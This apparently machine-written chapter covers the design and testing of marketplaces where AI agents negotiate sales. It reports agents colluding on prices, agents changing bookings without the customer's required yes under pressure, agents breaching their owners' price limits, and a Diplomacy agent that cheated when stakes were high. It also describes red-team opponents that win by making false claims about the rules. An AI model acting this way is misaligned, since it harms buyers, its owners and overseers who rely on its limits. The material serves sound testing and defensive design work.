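Now suppose the other shop sees the cut only after a delay, and responds by selling at cost for ten days. The first shop gains an extra 29 for each day of delay, then loses 300 during the price war. The cut isn't worthwhile if the delay is one day, but a two-week delay brings in an extra 406, which more than covers the loss. The operator can thus encourage competition by hiding prices from rival sellers or publishing them late. This only partly protects the first shop from retaliation, because a rival that has sold nothing for five days will suspect a price cut. With equal prices, that would happen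 only 3% of the time.

More sellers also make coordination harder. With eight shops at 100, each gains 7.5 a day, and a price cut would bring 51.5 more. A ten-day price war would cost 75, so the cut pays off after two days. However, Anthropic's experiments included groups of up to eight, so adding sellers may not be enough to keep agents competing.

The order in which sellers set prices matters differently from the response race. If two shops post visible prices for a single sale, the later one has the advantage, because it can see a price of 85 and post 84. If they choose simultaneously, neither can see the other's price first, and competition should push both prices down towards 40. When the sale repeats, neither taking turns nor choosing simultaneously guarantees low prices. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that firms taking turns to set prices can sustain high ones, even if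 each responds only to the other's current price.

Learning programs behave in line with this. In a 2020 study of simultaneous pricing by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. Timo Klein found in 2021 that algorithms taking turns could also learn to keep prices high, sometimes at a fixed level and sometimes in cycles. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that language-model agents setting prices simultaneously also charged high prices, and that small changes in prompt wording affected how high. These studies used different markets, so they don't show which order is safer. But an operator shouldn't expect simultaneous pricing alone to prevent collusion.

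High prices aren't proof of collusion, either. From the second round on, prices in Struski and colleagues' markets averaged $2.18 to $2.26 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, above the competitive $2, and many agents undercut each other by a cent. Other researchers have read both patterns as signs of collusion. But if language models don't reach the competitive price even without colluding, that price is the wrong benchmark. In Anthropic's experiment, the messages about minimum prices show that the groups with a private channel colluded. The groups without one could be tested by running the same agents with each seller's listings hidden from the other sellers. If prices fell, the listings were probably helping the agents coordinate.

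A marketplace shouldn't hide prices from everyone, because buyers need them to compare offers. If a buyer can't see that one shop charges 62 and another 85, the cheaper shop gains little from its low price. But publishing every price can lead sellers to charge more. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They attributed the rise to weaker competition, since firms could now see any discount a rival gave.

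A call for sealed offers nearly separates the two effects. The buyer's agent can compare all the offers it requested, while each seller sees only its own. The operator can publish averages after a few weeks so that newcomers know roughly what a bicycle costs. A seller could still pose as a buyer to collect its rivals' prices. A small deposit for each call, returned if the buyer makes a purchase, would make doing that every day expensive, but honest buyers who decide not to buy would also lose their deposits.

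## Enforcing the protocol and testing it before use

Sealed offers, random turns and penalties work only if software applies them to every message. The designer has to write the rules in a form a program can check, and then test how real agents behave under them.

### The bicycle protocol as a state machine

A state machine lists the situations a negotiation can be in, the messages each agent may send in each situation, and which situation each message leads to. The table gives one for the bicycle, with alternating offers, at most ten offers in total and a penalty for abandoning the deal.

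| State | Who may move | Messages, and the state each leads to | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Seller | Offer (buyer to reply); leave (no deal) | No deal after 60 seconds |
| Buyer to reply | Buyer | Accept (agreed); offer (seller to reply); leave (no deal) | No deal after 60 seconds |
| Seller to reply | Seller | Accept (agreed); offer (buyer to reply); leave (no deal) | No deal after 60 seconds |
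| Agreed | Either | Buyer confirms handover (completed); either agent pays the penalty and leaves (broken) | Broken after the handover date, and the operator decides who pays |
| Completed, broken or no deal | Nobody | None | – |

The server also counts the offers and records the number, price and expiry time of the open one. Each new offer cancels the previous one. After the tenth offer, the other agent can only accept or leave.

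*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a program library that checks such a design before any agent uses it. The protocol must have at least one final state, no moves out of a final state, and a destination for every move it allows. Agents must be able to reach every state from the start, and to reach a final state from wherever they are. If the designer added a pause for consulting the owner but forgot the message that ends it, the library would reject the protocol because agents could never leave the pause. With that message added, the protocol would pass, but an owwho never answers could still hold up the sale, so every waiting state also needs a time limit.

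The library also checks extensions. A bicycle shop could add a message that requests photographs, because the remaining steps would still follow the original rules. It couldn't add an "instant sale" that reaches the agreed state without an acceptance.

### Rules in the prompt or in the software

An agent may break these rules if they are only written in its prompt. Sikaroudi tested this on 50 simulated airline tasks in which an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a customer's booking. The simulated customers at first refused to say it, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4.1 made a change without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. In a second version, software hid the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a yes, and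 neither model made an unconfirmed change.

That zero follows from the design, because the software and the scoring used the same test to decide whether a customer had said yes. The prompt's failures are more informative. Haiku never broke the rule when customers cooperated, so a test with only cooperative customers would have missed the problem. Checking only the final bookings would also have missed 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change in Haiku's first run under pressure. Those tasks still got full marks because the booking ended up correct. Enforcement had no statistically clear effect on how many tasks the agents completed.

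A marketplace can do the same by showing an agent only the messages that are legal in the current state. It should also explain why the options change, because in Sikaroudi's first live run a model treated an earlier result as unreliable when the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. But an operator can hide options only from agents that run on its own software. When someone else's agent connects over A2A, the server can only reject illegal messages after they arrive.

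### Three faults and their fixes

Suppose the seller offers 70 at noon and the offer stays open for 60 seconds. The buyer's agent accepts after 59 seconds, but the message takes two seconds to arrive. The buyer now expects a bicycle, while the seller thinks the offer has expired and may sell it to someone else. To prevent this, an acceptance should count only if it arrives, by the server's clock, before the offer it names expires. The server then sends both agents the result, and neither should treat the sale as agreed until it receives that notice.

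Lost messages need a similar rule. In the exchange for personal agents that Lorenzoni and colleagues built, every message has an ID number and a lifetime, and the system resends it if no acknowledgement arrives. If the server treated a resent acceptance as new, a shop with several identical bicycles could sell two to a buyer who wanted one. The server should therefore act on each ID number only once.

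Two acceptances can cross if both sides have an offer open. Suppose the seller's offer of 80 stays open after the buyer has offered 60, and both agents accept at the same moment. The seller has then agreed to 60 and the buyer to 80. The state machine above prevents this by cancelling old offers. A protocol that keeps them open needs a rule for setting the price. If the server counts whichever acceptance arrives first, the agent with the faster connection gets the worse price, since a seller whose acceptance arrives first sells for 60 instead of 80. Setting the price at 70 would avoid that and give both sides better terms than they had accepted.

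Some protocol languages rule out contradictory messages without a central server. *Langshaw* (2026) gives an example in which the buyer's "accept" and "reject" messages both fill in the same field, "done", so sending one prevents the buyer from sending the other. This works because only the buyer controls the field. If the seller could fill it in too, each might do so before hearing from the other. In such languages, recorded information never changes. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) points out that a revised offer therefore needs a new version number, and a final agreement needs a message that blocks all later versions.

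An agent can also follow every public rule and still ask for 35, less than its owner's limit of 40. Zhang and colleagues counted serious violations by 13 models in simulated price talks, including breaches of the agent's own limit and invalid moves. Seven models committed none. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, with violations in 2.1% of negotiations, or about 100 a year for a shop that held 5,000 negotiations annually. GLM-5.1 got the best terms of any model in the deals it closed, yet it committed violations in 1.3% of negotiations. Good bargaining therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect its limit, so software has to check each offer before it goes out.

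### Who may check the reservation price

The operator's server can't run this check unless the owner gives it the limit of 40. An operator that earns a commission on the price, or runs agents of its own, could profit from knowing the limit. The agent already has the limit, but it made the mistake. The check is safest in separate software on the owner's side, between the agent and the marketplace.

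Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a payment system that works this way. The agent can't sign transactions, so it must submit them to a separate program that holds the signing key and applies eight checks, including spending limits and a list of approved recipients. Anything that fails a check goes to the owner for approval. The program reads the amount from the transaction rather than from the agent's description of it, and stores the limits where the agent can't change them. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions automatically, while blocking or referring to the owner no more than 5% of legitimate ones. These figures are hypotheses for a future test.

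For the bicycle, the marketplace would accept only signed offers and acceptances, and the seller's software would refuse to sign a deal that left the seller worse off than keeping the bicycle. The software would have to check all the terms, because an offer of 42 looks acceptable but leaves the seller with only 37 if it includes delivery, which costs the seller 5. The software should report a refusal only to the seller's agent, because a buyer who learned that it had blocked an offer of 39 could guess the seller's limit.

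### The Oxford study of structured talks

In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao, at the University of Oxford, tested the message checker they propose for A2A. Two agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, the total value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

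The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the unstructured condition they talked freely, and in the structured condition they had to use fixed message types. The verified condition added the checker, which sent back any message that broke a firm rule, such as one with the wrong turn number, and attached a warning to suspicious messages. One of the proposed rules would not suit the bicycle sale. It stops an agent from making its own terms worse twice in a row without giving a reason, but a seller who lowers the price from 90 to 80 to 75 is bargaining normally.

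Each condition had 30 trials with each of two small Llama models. The table shows the results.

| Model | Condition | Talks that ended in a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unstructured | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verified | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
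| Llama 4 Scout | Unstructured | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Verified | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Structured messages at first appeared to raise Llama 3.1's success rate by 30 percentage points, but the gain shrank to about 3 once the unstructured baseline was corrected. That baseline had appeared to be 70% because the program that read the conversations missed some agreements. A corrected program found 27 deals in a new set of 30 conversations. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the other three and found that two had also ended in agreement. In one, the agent never wrote the word "accept", and in the other it wrote the word on the wrong line. The audit covered only Llama 3.1, so the 93.3% for Llama 4 Scout may also be too low.

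With 30 trials, a perfect rate of reaching a deal with structured messages doesn't rule out a failure rate of almost 10%. Llama 4 Scout's efficiency rose by 7.4 points with structured messages, about 3.5 times the standard error, so that gain is probably real. Llama 3.1 showed no such gain, and its deals were worth only about as much as an even split.

Adding the checker made no clear difference to average efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao consider more consistent results its most reliable benefit, since the standard deviation fell for both models. The fall from 15.2 to 8.3 for Llama 3.1 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 6.6 to 5.8 for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance.

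### The truthful-bidding auction

In the study's auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and each submitted a sealed bid. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. A bid therefore determines whether an agent wins but not what it pays, so no bid can do better than the agent's true value, whatever its rivals do. If everyone bids truthfully, the agent with a value of 90 wins, pays 65 and gains 25. If it bid 75 instead, it would still win and pay 65, but if it bid 60, it would lose the item and the gain. Bidding 100 would change the result only if a rival bid between 90 and 100, and then the agent would pay more than the item was worth to it.

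Llama 4 Scout always bid truthfully, and Llama 3.1 rarely did. Thirty trials are enough to establish a difference that large, but they can't show that Llama 4 Scout bids truthfully in general, because the problem was nearly the same in every trial.

Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, all high enough to beat a rival value of 65. Against a rival value of 88, a bid of 75 would have lost. Operators testing such an auction should include close values, because widely spaced ones hide this kind of error.

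The study's third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, failed. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded before the researchers ran out of their daily allowance of model calls. All three agents had to agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, which may have been too hard for such a small model. The researchers also mistakenly used identical prompts in all three conditions, and they did not save the conversations. The result therefore cannot show whether structured rules help three parties.

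### A test procedure

An operator can avoid most of these problems by planning its own tests in six steps:

1. Draw a set of reservation prices and use the same set under every version of the rules. Include pairs with nothing to gain from a trade, such as a seller at 60 and a buyer at 50.
2. Swap the seats, so that each agent plays both roles and opens half of the talks in each. Earlier experiments show that seat effects range from almost nothing to large.
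3. Change one rule at a time.
4. Pair different models with each other, as well as copies of the same model.
5. Add hostile opponents.
6. Save every message, including those that the software rejected, and follow each deal to handover in order to count broken ones.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark follows the first two steps closely. It gives every model the same negotiations, balances roles and who opens, and includes 600 cases in which no deal could benefit both sides. Without such cases, an agent that accepts everything would seem very good at reaching deals. Only one of the 13 models agreed to a deal in any of these cases, and it did so once.

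Changing one rule at a time shows which change had an effect. Liang and Xu, for example, tested numbers-only offers and talks without discounting as two separate variations on their supply-contract experiment. If an operator introduced a turn limit and a ban on free text together, it couldn't tell which had changed the price.

Albayaydh and Zhao paired each model only with a copy of itself, but agents in a real market will often run on different models. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat the choice of model as a strategy in a larger game. They estimate how well each model does against the others and look for combinations in which no agent's owner would gain by switching models. In a marketplace, the tester should also vary the order of identical offers to detect agents that favour the first one they receive.

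### How many negotiations to run

The number of negotiations depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a new rule changes the average price of similar bicycles by 2, and prices have a standard deviation of 10. The usual formula for the number of negotiations under each rule is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² = 392.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of 2 in four cases out of five. Halving the difference to 1 would require four times as many negotiations. With only 30 under each rule, the test could reliably detect only a price difference of about 7 or more.

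Using the same reservation prices under both rules makes the test more efficient, because the tester can compare the two results for each pair. If the reservation prices account for 60% of the variation in prices, about 160 pairs are enough. The tester should also count each failed negotiation as a gain of zero for both sides. Otherwise a rule that makes difficult negotiations fail could appear to improve the average deal.

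Testers need far more trials to catch rare breaches. The Diplomacy agent that kept 99.8% of its contracts broke one in 500, so a tester would need about 1,500 contracts for a 95% chance of seeing a breach. That agent also waited to cheat until it had a lot to gain. A test that includes only deals over cheap bicycles might never give an agent that opportunity, so some of the deals should involve large sums or be the last between two parties.

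### Hostile opponents

A tester can start with a few opponents that have fixed characters. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against sellers that beg, insult or refuse to concede. A Qwen3-30B buyer without special training had slightly negative average rewards against the begging and insulting sellers, while a buyer trained on the financial results of its deals kept a positive gain against all three.

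Fixed characters can miss weaknesses that a seller with money at stake would find. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, therefore built an opponent that improves through a program that repeatedly rewrites its instructions and keeps the versions that earn the most against a particular agent. In one game, two players had to split 100, and each needed at least 30 to break even, which left 40 to share. Before this search, the opponent gained 20 to 22, about half of that 40. Afterwards it averaged 39 against GPT-5.2 and more than 40 against the other five target models, so those five did worse on average than if they had refused every offer. Each average comes from 20 games, but most of the gains are too large to be chance.

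The successful messages often made false claims about the rules or the scoring, but every move was formally valid, so a message checker would have let the messages through. A limit check on the owner's side would have blocked the deals that were worse than no deal, but an agent could still accept a gain of 1 out of 40. The operator could make false claims less convincing by sending its notices through a channel that neither party can write to.

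Wang and colleagues also had each target model turn its worst losses into a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. In the splitting game, every model then averaged a gain of between 1.6 and 9.3 against the same opponent, still well below an even share of 20. Preliminary tests against newly optimised opponents also went well in most settings, but not all. The operator should repeat the search after each fix, because an opponent that failed against the new prompt may find another weakness.

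An opponent's profit doesn't show how far an agent is from ideal play. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough that the equilibrium can be calculated. It compares the agents' results with that equilibrium and also tests them against rational and hostile opponents. The agents conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. Departing from equilibrium isn't always a weakness, since two agents that both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma do better than they would at equilibrium. The tests against hostile opponents are therefore more direct evidence of exploitation than the comparison with equilibrium.

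### What equal scores can hide

The share of talks that end in a deal is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of possible deals and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but Doubao took an average of 52% of the surplus while Claude took 69%, a difference worth about 10 on the bicycle.

Even players who achieve a similar surplus can behave differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after every reply. Groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible surplus, GPT-4o 62% and the Bayesian agents 80%.

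People and GPT-4o scored almost the same but traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but still had the highest total.

Each group in this experiment contained only one kind of player, so GPT-4o's generosity benefited other copies of GPT-4o and didn't lower the group's total. Against Bayesian agents, the same generosity could have greatly reduced its earnings, so testers need to include mixed pairs. The experiment also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, and the researchers wrote the Bayesian agents for this game. The percentages are a poor guide to current models, but newer agents could also earn similar totals in different ways.

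A tester also can't assume that an agent that understands its opponent will bargain well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, colour and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and scored the results from 0, for walking away, to 1, for an agent's ideal deal.

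When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is statistically clear, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. The agents understood the list, and their written reasoning usually described the other side's priorities correctly. But sellers used this knowledge mainly to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. The final price was also more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either agent cared about price.

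Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. This didn't make the deals more efficient. When both agents had the lists, 20% of talks failed with the requirement and 13% without it. Adding "give" and "ask" fields to a message format is therefore unlikely to improve trades by itself.

The result may not hold for stronger models or more precise information. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their agents the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden traits, such as its reservation price and urgency. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's play and the best play they could calculate. Telling the model the actual traits closed the entire gap, but GPT-4o mini barely improved even with that information. An agent that leaks its owner's limit may therefore lose little to one opponent and a great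 deal to the model that replaces it, so the operator should repeat its tests whenever a widely used model changes.
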